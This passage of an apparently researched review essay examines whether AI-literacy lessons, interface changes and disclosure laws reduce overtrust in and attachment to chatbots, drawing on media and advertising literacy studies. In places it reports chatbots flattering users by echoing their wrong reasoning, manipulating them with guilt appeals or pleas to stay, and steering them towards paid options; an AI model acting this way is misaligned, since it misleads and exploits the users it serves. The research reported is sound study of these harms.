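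Puppart and Aru suggest that students accept wrong answers partly because they think too quickly. Students who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (correlation −0.41). But students who spent longer on its right answers also rejected more of them (0.35). Slower students may have been keener to solve the puzzles themselves. Telling people to take their time might therefore lead them to reject more answers without making them better at telling which are wrong.

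### Practice, and advice about particular questions

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, they then received a goal and a prompt (the request typed into the chatbot), predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary.

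Two days later, these students and others who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts left out important details, but the students did not know this. The final sample was 76 students from the workshop and 40 others.

The workshop students accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They accepted almost as many of the good prompts as the other group (74.4% against 79.2%). When they accepted a vague prompt, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, about twice as often as the others. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt was good enough to produce a correct answer.

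Students who did not take the workshop tended to write worse final answers when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Workshop students could replace a good prompt without a similar loss, presumably because they knew what a prompt needed to contain. They averaged 11.4 out of 20 on the science problems, compared with 10.3 for the others.

Several features of the study make the benefit less certain. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test, so the remaining workshop students may have been more diligent than the comparison group, who had to turn up only once. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations and instead inferred the quality of an answer from the quality of the prompt. The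 workshop group did better on a standard index of how well students distinguished good prompts from vague ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A much shorter lesson had clear effects in a randomised trial. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation lasting 3 minutes and 40 seconds, another saw seven images with the same messages, and a control group saw a poster on healthy eating. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). Some questions were classed as lower-risk, such as "What is gout?", and others as higher-risk because the answer depends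 on the patient, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout.

| | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intention to ask lower-risk questions** | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| **Intention to ask higher-risk questions** | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| **Trust in ChatGPT (1–5)** | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Trust fell, but people remained just as willing to ask the safer questions. The gap in willingness between safer and riskier questions was 0.77 points in the control group and 1.52 among people who watched the animation. This shows discernment about which questions to ask, not which answers to believe. Someone who asks only what "gout" means can still get a wrong definition and accept it.

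Ayre and colleagues measured intentions straight after a lesson that explained which questions were risky, with images giving examples of questions to try and to avoid. Participants may therefore have been repeating the advice, and the researchers warn that intentions often do not lead to action. The advice also reflects what ChatGPT could do in late 2023 and early 2024. Such advice needs regular revision, or people will keep avoiding questions that chatbots have become able to answer.

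Resisting persuasion also takes discernment. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, people took a lesson of about 15 minutes in which they acted out a language model's training. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money from them without saying what it was for, and the third, a hotel-booking assistant, steered them towards "featured" hotels.

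The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role-play than after a video on the history of AI. For example, if 50% of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the role-play group would be. The result was only just statistically significant, and the payments were imaginary. The lesson also included examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about these tactics from the effect of learning how language models work.

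Persuasion became less successful in all three situations, including the request from a genuine charity. The paper acknowledges that the lesson may make people more resistant to legitimate appeals as well as manipulation. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the role-play gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, which hints at some discernment. But that comparison leaves out everyone who refused, so the remaining groups are small and may differ in other ways.

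### Why the results differ

Practice could explain why the French workshop worked better than the Estonian text. Students can know that ChatGPT makes mistakes without knowing how to find them, and the workshop had them practise finding and fixing weak prompts and answers. This fits Gendler's view that rehearsal changes automatic responses more than argument does. The role-play was also active, but its participants practised acting as a language model rather than checking one's answers.

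The workshop also took nearly 30 times as long as the text, so the extra time may have mattered more than the practice. Time cannot be the whole explanation, because Ayre and colleagues changed people's intentions in under four minutes. Only a trial with equally long lessons could separate the two effects.

Specific advice may matter as much as practice. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text warned people that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data, and overreliance fell. That warning told people when to be suspicious, as did the Australian advice about personal medical questions. A general statement that language models predict tokens applies equally to every answer, right or wrong. It gives people a reason to trust all answers less but no way to pick out the bad ones. (Chiang and Yin did not study language models, whose errors are harder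 to predict from the type of question.)

The researchers also measured different things. Puppart and Aru recorded which answers students accepted, while Ayre and colleagues asked what people intended to do. The French results are a reason for caution about intentions, because Clerc and colleagues' questionnaires on students' attitudes to AI and awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict how the students used the chatbot or how well they did on the science problems. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, too, people who rated their literacy higher after the lesson were no harder to persuade. A lesson could therefore change how people behave without changing what they say about themselves, or the other way round.

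### Overtrust among people who know about AI

If knowledge protected people from overtrust, those who know a lot about AI should judge its answers better. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT's help. On average they got 13 right, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample who worked without AI, but they believed they had got 16.5 right.

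Much of this overconfidence probably came from overtrust in ChatGPT. Participants guessed that it would have solved nearly 18 of the problems alone, but it averaged 13.7. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per problem and often copied the question in and accepted the answer.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21, but did no better on the problems. The researchers also asked how confident people were in each answer, to measure how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If you picked one right and one wrong answer by the same participant at random, there was on average a 62% chance that the participant had been more confident in the right one. Guessing would give 50%. People with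 higher AI literacy were no better at this.

The study shows that people who believe they understand AI are not noticeably better at spotting its errors, which weakens the case that such understanding protects them. It does not establish that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", a claim Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, makes in the university's announcement. The correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated their scores, and the other two parts of the literacy scale, on critical appraisal and practical use, showed no reliable link with overestimation. Because people rated their own literacy, the correlation may also reflect no more than general self-confidence.

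*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) measured knowledge with a test as well as self-ratings. It compared 96 university students on an AI course with 83 people who had no background in AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots all moved in the same way but "thought out loud" differently. One gave reasons for its moves, another just announced them ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers.

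The numbers were values that the robot's program had calculated for its possible actions, but they had no labels, so nobody watching could tell which number belonged to which action. The AI students rated the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they had recently taken exams on the technique behind the robots and were in a good position to notice how little they could learn from the display. People without an AI background did not clearly rate either robot as more intelligent. Overall, the odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were about twice as great among the AI students.

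Both groups had what Ehsan and colleagues call "unwarranted faith in numbers", but for different reasons. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, reports that the AI students associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking even when they could not fully make sense of them. Some of the others saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. Tully and colleagues similarly found that people who know little about AI tend to see it as magical. Training may replace that awe with a professional habit of respecting anything that looks like a calculation.

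The study concerns robots, not chatbots, and participants ranked them without having to act on their advice. Both groups gave the highest overall ranking to the robot that gave reasons. A separate language program wrote those reasons to sound like a person explaining the same moves, so they did not record how the robot decided. The fluent explanations impressed people with and without training in AI, and language models routinely produce such explanations.

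Some evidence does link knowledge of AI to less overtrust. Puppart and Aru cite a study of clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which those "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those "extremely familiar" with it. They also cite research on national security decisions in which people who knew more about AI were less prone to both over-relying and under-relying on it. Familiarity may help most when people also know the subject well enough to check the advice, as clinicians do.

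### Changing the interface

If lessons have modest effects, designers could instead change how a chatbot presents its answers. Bo and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some of the advice was good and some was bad. Participants could earn a bonus for correct answers.

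This two-step method lets researchers see whether the chatbot's advice changed people's minds, because people answer once before seeing it. Puppart and Aru showed the question and the chatbot's answer together, so a student who accepted a wrong solution might have made the same mistake alone.

Bo and colleagues tested three ways to reduce overreliance on a language model. One group of participants saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the answer. Another saw highlighting on words for which the model's uncertainty was high. A third received an "implicit answer", which offered guidance but left people to work out the conclusion. These measures could reduce overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also ignored more of the good advice.

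There were partial exceptions. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance for the law school questions but not for the jars, and there were only two law school questions, so it is hard to know how far that result extends. In both tasks, the implicit answer made people better at relying on themselves when they should, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect and gave people a worse impression of the advice.

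Highlighting marks the model's uncertainty about which token to write next, not about whether a statement is true. A word may be highlighted because the model gave "large" and "big" similar probabilities, even though either word would make the same factual claim. Users who know how tokens are chosen could allow for this, but Bo and colleagues did not teach their participants about it.

People also became more confident after some of their wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice. Feedback might correct this by showing users which answers were wrong, so that they could learn when to be careful. But in ordinary use, users often don't notice a chatbot's mistakes. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, who led the law school test study, says that current tools do not help people learn from their mistakes, and suggests that a chatbot could ask users to explain their reasoning. Her experiments did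 not test this idea. In a second study, with 452 people, participants overestimated their own scores even though the researchers offered extra money for accurate estimates.

Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend changing the models. Developers could train them to express uncertainty when they are likely to be wrong, instead of rewarding the confident tone that human raters often prefer. The researchers support education too, but expect it to achieve less and less if the products encourage reliance. They also doubt that better models will eliminate the problem, because the remaining errors will be more convincing.

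### Advice that nobody can mark

All these tests require researchers to know the right answer, or at least which questions are risky. A user who asks a companion chatbot whether to leave her husband has no correct answer to check its advice against. Overtrust and attachment are also most likely to occur together when people seek personal advice, since Zhang and Sreepada found that more attached users trusted AI more and asked it for more personal advice.

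Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by their outcomes. They would count it as overreliance if a user followed the advice and did not achieve what she wanted. Researchers might have to wait days or weeks to find out. But good advice can turn out badly. A woman might sensibly take a chatbot's advice to accept a new job, then lose it a month later when the firm closes. Researchers could compare large groups of users so that luck averages out, but they could not say with confidence that any one person had relied too much.

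A chatbot may also repeat the user's own view. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by usefulness in a survival situation, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The worse a person's own ranking was, the worse the AI's advice tended to be, apparently because the model built on the user's reasoning instead of correcting it. Someone already inclined to leave her husband could mistake this agreement for an independent opinion.

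The participants did the exercise before and after training in how to write prompts. For some, the training focused on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. According to preliminary results, the training made the AI copy users' wrong rankings less, so its advice improved, although their errors still influenced it. This kind of lesson could help a user without making her more sceptical, because the AI would give her better advice. But she would have to remember to ask for an independent view, and someone who has come to a companion for comfort may not want one.

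## What media and advertising literacy programmes have achieved

Researchers have only recently begun to test lessons about chatbots, but for more than 40 years teachers have explained to classes how television, news and advertising work, hoping that people who understand a message will be harder to sway.

### False news

The largest recent reviews concern misinformation. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024) combines 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. On average, people who had taken a lesson did 0.60 standard deviations better than people who had not, but the effect depended heavily on what the researchers measured. The last column of the table shows what percentage of taught people would do better than the average untaught person if scores followed a bell curve, which would be 50% for a lesson with no effect.

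| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Taught people who beat the untaught average |
|---|---|---|
| **Believing false stories less** | 0.27 | 61% |
| **Telling true stories from false ones** | 0.76 | 78% |
| **Sharing false stories less** | 1.04 | 85% |

Discernment improved more than belief in false stories fell, which is encouraging for efforts to reduce overtrust. The comparison is rough because the figures probably come from different sets of experiments. *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar average effect of 0.53 across 33 studies.

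Oddly, the lessons changed what people shared much more than what they believed. Perhaps a slight doubt is enough to stop someone sharing a story because they lose nothing by not sharing it. Someone who uses an AI companion gives up an evening's comfort if they act on a slight doubt, so a lesson is unlikely to change their behaviour as easily.

Jeong, Cho and Hwang reviewed 51 programmes in *Media Literacy Interventions* (2012) and calculated an average effect of 0.37. They found that programmes with several sessions worked better than those with one. The average combines outcomes as different as knowledge of the media, attitudes and behaviour, so it cannot show whether people acted differently afterwards. For example, a programme with an effect of 0.64 on knowledge and 0.10 on behaviour would have the same average.

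Fewer studies have examined how media literacy affects people's feelings and relationships. *The relationship between media literacy and well-being*, a meta-analysis, found only 15 studies to include. *Wellbeing-focused media literacy interventions in secondary schools*, published in 2026, is only the plan for a review of whether such teaching improves the well-being of 11- to 18-year-olds.

### Advertising

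Advertising resembles companion chatbots more closely than false news does, because an advertisement can influence someone who believes nothing false. A child may know that a company wants to sell her chocolate spread and still want it.

Marketing researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what consumers know about sellers' tactics and aims. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, trace it to a model that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. According to the model, people who recognise an attempt to persuade them can cope with it, for example by examining the message more critically. Recognition can also change what the message means to them, as when a reader realises that a face cream's manufacturer paid for a friendly blog post about it. Persuasion knowledge is a form of influence knowledge, and a user of a companion chatbot might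 reinterpret a guilt appeal in the same way.

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that persuasion knowledge usually makes consumers more resistant to marketing and less favourable towards it, although results vary considerably. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, which covered 61 papers, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) found that disclosing sponsorship made people think less well of the brand and the source. Recognising the content as advertising helped people remember the brand but did not by itself change their opinion of it. Their opinion changed when they understood that the content was trying to influence them. If chatbots are similar, users will gain little from knowing only that a companion is an AI, and more from knowing how its design acts on them.

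The evidence about children is less favourable. *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?* (2009) reports a survey of 296 children aged 8 to 12. Children who saw more television advertising tended to want the advertised products more, and neither recognising advertisements nor knowing that they aim to sell weakened this link. Understanding that advertisements try to change people's minds weakened it only among children aged 10 and over. Among younger children, the link was stronger in those who understood this.

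*Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* (2011) offers an explanation. To protect herself, a child has to remember what she knows about advertising while a commercial is entertaining her, and then use it against her wish for the product. But modern advertisements appeal mainly to feeling, so children watch them without thinking hard, and young children are still poor at controlling their impulses and emotions. The article therefore distinguishes having knowledge from using it, and also proposes teaching a sceptical attitude, which takes less effort to apply. Hoek (2020) found some support for this explanation in a study of 48 children. Thinking about what they knew of advertising helped only those who were good at controlling their impulses, and it did not change how much the children said they wanted the product.

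Children can learn about advertising. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission tested Admongo, an online game that teaches children to ask who is responsible for an advertisement, what its actual message is and what the advertiser wants them to do. *Leveling Up to Literacy* (Givens, 2020) compared 390 children aged 8 to 12 who had played part of the game with 401 who had not. The players scored about nine percentage points higher on a 25-question test, or roughly two more correct answers. The difference may overstate the benefit, because more children dropped out of the group assigned to play, and those who stayed may have been keener. The commission had not designed the game to make children resist advertising, and the test measured only their knowledge.

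Other researchers have tested whether trained children want the advertised product less. De Jans, Hudders and Cauberghe (2017), in *Advertising literacy training*, taught children about product placement, in which a company gets its product into a film or programme. The children understood it better immediately and a week later. But this understanding affected whether they would ask for the product only among children who already did not much like advertising. Knowledge may mostly help people who already have some wish to resist, and many users of AI companions have no such wish.

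*Effects of Media Literacy Intervention on Weight-Control Products Digital Marketing Targeting Adolescents* reports gains after a school programme in students' knowledge (a coefficient of 0.09), critical attitudes (0.14) and confidence that they could resist persuasion (0.22). Their intention to buy such products fell by 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. The contrast between these results is limited, because the gain in knowledge was hardly larger than the fall in intention. Still, as after the Würzburg persuasion module, students felt more confident without a clear change in what they intended to do.

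### What kind of warning works

Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Strengthening Children’s Advertising Defenses*, tested whether a well-timed warning could help children resist advertising where stored knowledge does not. They showed 159 Dutch children aged 8 to 10 part of a popular television series, followed by a commercial break that included an advertisement for Nutella. Just before the break, a cartoon monster warned some of the children that "commercials want you to like and buy their products". It told others that commercials are not always fair and sometimes say untrue things. For half of each warned group, the monster also appeared during the advertisements with a red flag, as a reminder. A control group saw no warning. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 4.

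| Warning | Scepticism about the advertisement | Desire for Nutella |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.17 | 3.07 |
| **Commercials want you to buy** | 2.06 | 2.76 |
| **The same, with a reminder** | 2.46 | 2.89 |
| **Commercials can be untrue** | 2.76 | 2.60 |
| **The same, with a reminder** | 2.85 | 2.68 |

Warning children that the advertisement was there to sell had no reliable effect on anything the researchers measured. It did not make them more aware of that purpose, probably because most of them already knew it. Children who got no warning averaged 3.27 out of 4 on this measure. Most adults who use a companion app also know that it is a machine, so telling them again may have no effect.

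The warning about untruths made children more sceptical, and more sceptical children wanted Nutella less. Rozendaal and colleagues conclude that this warning lowers desire by raising scepticism. That is plausible, but the link between scepticism and desire is a correlation, and desire did not differ significantly when they compared all five groups. With only about 30 children in each group, they could easily have missed a real effect. When they combined the two groups warned about untruths, these children wanted Nutella less than the unwarned group, by almost half a standard deviation. How often a child already ate Nutella predicted desire more strongly than scepticism did. The reminder made no detectable difference with either warning.

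Some studies have had better results. In *Reducing Children's Susceptibility to Commercials*, an experiment with 206 children aged 5 to 10, giving children facts about advertising made them less susceptible to it by increasing their knowledge and scepticism. In *Promoting Resilience to Food Commercials Decreases Susceptibility to Unhealthy Food Decision-Making*, training on food advertising reduced the influence of commercials on children's food choices. An earlier pilot, *Food Advertising Literacy Training Reduces the Importance of Taste*, spread such training over four sessions in a week, two of them at home. Children can therefore learn to resist advertising, but knowing its purpose does not reliably make them do so.

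A lesson on chatbots modelled on the more successful warning would tell users that a companion's words may be insincere or untrue. The persuasion training for voice assistants did something close to this.

### Retouched photographs

Magazines and advertisers often edit photos to make models look thinner or smoother, and many women feel worse about their bodies after seeing these photos. France and Norway have passed laws requiring labels on edited images, as Marist Poll reports. These laws rest on reasoning similar to the common assumption about chatbots. If the harm comes from mistaking something artificial for something real, learning that it is artificial should reduce the harm.

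*A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers* covers 15 experiments on young women's body image and concludes that disclaimer labels were ineffective overall. According to YFile, the news site of Canada's York University, 11 of the experiments found no effect on body dissatisfaction, three found a medium-sized benefit and one found harm. Warning labels made some women feel worse, especially those who were already unhappy with their bodies and had adopted thinness as their own ideal. In one result, women who already restricted their eating ate less after seeing a model with a warning label than after seeing her without one. *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), a meta-analysis, also describes the earlier findings as divergent, so the labels did not fail in every study.

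*Effect of digital alteration information and disclaimer labels* (2019) tested whether labels on fashion advertisements help more when women first read an explanation of digital alteration. Before looking at advertisements with or without labels, 363 female undergraduates read one of three news stories. One explained that the images in such advertisements are unrealistic, another dealt with how women compare themselves with models, and a control story was about magazine sales. The labels did not help, whichever story the women had read. Those who had read about digital alteration were more dissatisfied with their bodies than those who had read about sales. The explanation itself seems to have done harm, perhaps because it made the women think about their appearance before they saw the advertisements.

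A woman can compare herself with a photograph even if she knows it is inaccurate, just as one line in an optical illusion can look longer to someone who has measured both and found them equal. The label corrects her belief about the photograph, but may not stop the comparison. Some of the distress may also come from the ideal itself, which women still encounter in shops, films and other people's remarks even when magazines label their pictures.

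Longer programmes can do better. *Digital Interventions for Improving Body Dissatisfaction in Children and Emerging Adults*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials with 5,251 participants, found small to medium reductions in body dissatisfaction and in how much people compared their appearance with others'. The programmes did not improve eating behaviour, and there were signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. Many of the programmes tried to weaken the wish to be thin or to make people kinder to themselves, which goes well beyond explaining how editors alter photographs. *Altered Images* reports that the effective school programmes included media literacy, though their effects were small and did not always last. The equivalent for users of AI companions would be a programme that addressed loneliness as well as explaining how language models work.

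### Performers and influencers

Television characters are a better comparison for language models than chocolate spread or photographs, which people don't usually feel close to. Viewers form parasocial bonds with characters even though they know the characters are fictional. A fan of a long-running drama sees the actors' names in the credits every week and has probably watched them give interviews as themselves. She knows that someone wrote a character's lines, yet she may worry about that character between episodes.

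A parasocial relationship, the lasting illusion of knowing a media figure personally, takes time to develop. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2020) distinguishes it from parasocial interaction, the sense during a single viewing that the figure is talking to the viewer. The German study of the chatbot Kai measured parasocial interaction, after one conversation.

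Influencers are real people who build a following on social media and often advertise to it, but a fan may overlook that a company has paid for the recommendation. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) combined 71 papers and found that influencers affect both consumers' engagement and their purchasing.

Boerman and van Reijmersdal showed children aged 8 to 12 a sponsored YouTube video, in some cases with a notice that the brand was paying the YouTuber to advertise. Children who correctly remembered the notice were more likely to recognise the advertising and understand its purpose. Understanding that the video aimed to sell something lowered their desire for the product. It also lowered their opinion of the brand, except among children who had a strong bond with the YouTuber.

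Strongly attached children had the knowledge, but it did not affect their opinion. Zhang and Sreepada similarly found that worry about AI's risks did not weaken the link between attachment and trust. However, the researchers could not assign children to feel strongly or weakly about a YouTuber, so devoted fans may have differed in other ways. The study tested whether knowledge changes children's response to a brand, not whether it weakens their bond with the YouTuber. On the second question, the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which a disclosure reminded children how much they dislike advertising in such videos, and they trusted the influencer less as a result. Evidence of bad faith may weaken a bond with a performer more than evidence of artifice, which fans of a television drama accept from the start.

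### Where chatbots differ

Unlike advertisements, chatbots can reply to the user, which probably makes knowledge less protective. A commercial cannot answer a child who thinks it is lying, so her doubt stands. A companion user can raise her doubt with the chatbot and receive a warm, candid answer, as happened with the forum member who questioned Wren about his code and became fonder of him. The chatbot may also mention her sister's operation or adopt her sense of humour. A lesson can describe such tactics only in general terms, and she would have to recognise them in messages about her own life. Because she is also writing half of the conversation, she has less attention left for remembering the lesson than someone watching a commercial.

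On the other hand, a commercial is over within a minute, while people choose repeatedly to use a companion and have time to reflect between conversations. If the main obstacle is recalling a lesson when it is needed, lessons should have more effect on decisions that users make between conversations. A teacher could ask students to decide in advance how much they will spend, or how they will respond to messages pleading with them to stay. Adults also control their impulses better than eight-year-olds, so the advertising studies may underestimate what adults could learn.

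However, time to reflect only helps people who want to use it. Some companion users have thought hard about their situation and decided they are happy with it, while others mostly spend the time between conversations looking forward to the next one. The women in the photograph experiments were also adults, and the labels still did little to help them.

The outcomes listed in these reviews of media literacy include belief, criticism, attitudes and behaviour, but not affection for a performer. The experiments on chatbots have the same gap. Fondness for a character in a drama rarely harms viewers, so few people would want to reduce it. People who know how television works can still form these bonds, but it is uncertain whether they would have been more attached if they had known less.

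## Labels, reminders and the laws that require them

Most laws on companion chatbots require companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human. This is identity knowledge, the most limited of the three kinds, and most adults with AI companions already have it. Labels on retouched photographs give similar information and have mostly failed to protect the women who see them. Some newer laws instead limit what a chatbot may do, mainly with children.

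### What companies must tell users

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some voice assistants and video game characters. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking a chatbot was human, the company must state clearly that the chatbot is not human. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend is unlikely to be misled, so the company may not have to remind its adult users that they are talking to an AI.

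Companies must do more for users they know are minors. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, remind the user that it is not human and suggest a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier draft before the California State Assembly would have required a notice at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that, whatever the user's age.

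New York's rule also covers adults. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat the notice at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Companies need not give the opening notice more than once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

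The New York notice does not have to mention feelings. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, says it also states that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but those words are not in the enacted section. A company can therefore comply without addressing what users believe about the chatbot's mind.

These intervals miss a lot of ordinary use. A 15-year-old in California who talks to a companion for two hours every evening may never see the three-hour reminder. A New Yorker with the same habit sees one notice every evening and probably stops reading it within weeks.

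Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but not this requirement.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article for companies and regulators. They are not binding. The Commission approved their content in July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The guidelines say that one prominent notice before the first conversation will usually be enough, but that periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" in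 riskier settings, including AI companions to which people may become attached. They set no interval for reminders and warn of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often.

Under the guidelines, telling users that a system "uses LLMs" is not enough on its own, because it does not make clear that they are talking to something artificial. A company could comply without telling users anything about how the system works. The notice is intended in the guidelines to help people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and adjust how much they trust the chatbot. The guidelines mention attachment mainly as a reason for extra reminders.

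In the US, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) names eleven states that had passed reminder rules by mid-2026.

| Reminder | States |
|---|---|
| **Every three hours for all users** | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| **Every three hours, for minors only** | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| **Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors** | Connecticut, Washington |

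Oregon's and Washington's laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### What a label does to a first impression

Several experiments have found that people value the same words less if they think a machine wrote them. In a 2024 paper in *PNAS*, Yin and colleagues asked people to describe a situation they were dealing with and sent each a reply from a person or a chatbot. They labeled some replies with the wrong source so they could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

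Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern in nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. AI wrote all the sympathetic replies, but participants who were told that a person had written them rated them as more empathic and supportive. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected, without being told, that their supposed human helper had used AI also rated the replies lower.

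A label can also affect closeness. In two experiments, Kleinert and colleagues had 492 people exchange answers to personal questions with a partner by text. In the more emotional exchanges, people felt closer to a language model than to a human partner when they thought the model was human. When they knew it was AI, they felt less close to it and put less effort into their own answers. This is good evidence that knowing a partner is AI can weaken a bond as it starts to form.

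Disclosure can also have a large effect on behaviour. In a field experiment that Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company phoned more than 6,000 customers to offer them loans. A voice chatbot sold about as many loans as skilled staff did when it didn't disclose that it was a machine. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, sales fell by almost 80%. The result may not apply to companion apps, because their users choose to talk to a chatbot and these customers did not.

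At least one experiment found that a label made little difference. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people talk to a partner about either their emotions or plain facts. The partner was always a person, but the researchers told some participants that it was a chatbot. People who talked about their emotions benefited more than those who talked about facts, and they benefited about equally whether they thought the partner was a person or a chatbot. Perhaps putting a feeling into words helps the speaker regardless of who is listening.

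### Why an established bond may be different

In most of these experiments, one group believed a human was listening and the other did not. The results show how much people lose when they learn that a supposed human is a program, as Robert Epstein did with Ivana. Companion app users never believed a human was listening, so a reminder cannot take that belief away. A relevant experiment would compare people who all know they are talking to AI, and remind only some of them.

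Labels also strongly affect first impressions, because someone judging a single reply knows only its words and its supposed source. After six months, a user has hundreds of conversations to judge by, all of which carried the label.

Some people will also have left before a reminder appears. Suppose 1,000 people try a companion app, 400 leave because of the notice at the start, and 60 of the remaining 600 become attached. The notice may have prevented some attachments among the 400. But the 60 all read it and continued, so a reminder would only repeat what they had already read. A label at the start could therefore work better than the same words three hours, or three months, later.

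This reasoning does not apply to everyone. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* pulled away from her companion for a time because she doubted that he really liked her. A notice at that point might have settled the question for her.

### The argument against reminders

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee) and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo (Michigan State University) argue that requiring reminders may not reduce attachment and could do harm.

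UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* cites researchers' point that, in multiple studies, people in relationships with chatbots knew their companions were not human and became strongly attached anyway. The interviews and forum studies support this. But a reminder does not have to teach users anything if its purpose is to make them think about something they know but have stopped thinking about.

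They also argue that people confide in chatbots because chatbots are not human and will not tease them or turn the whole school against them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener, so a reminder that the chatbot is not human could encourage a user to confide more and become more attached.

A 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues supports the first step. People talked about themselves to an animated interviewer, and those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things and showed sadness more openly than those who believed a person did. But again, this compares people who believed different things. Companion users already have the freedom of talking to a machine, and nobody has shown that a reminder makes them confide more.

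These two arguments partly conflict. If a reminder has no effect because users already know the fact, it should not make them confide more either. If being reminded of the fact does affect them, they might confide more, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear, or feel less close, as legislators hope.

The most serious argument against reminders is that they may cause distress. Some users get support from a chatbot but are sad that it is not human, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius says that a reminder may make an isolated person feel even more alone. The forum member who posted GPT-5's statement that it was not their old companion seems to have felt something like this.

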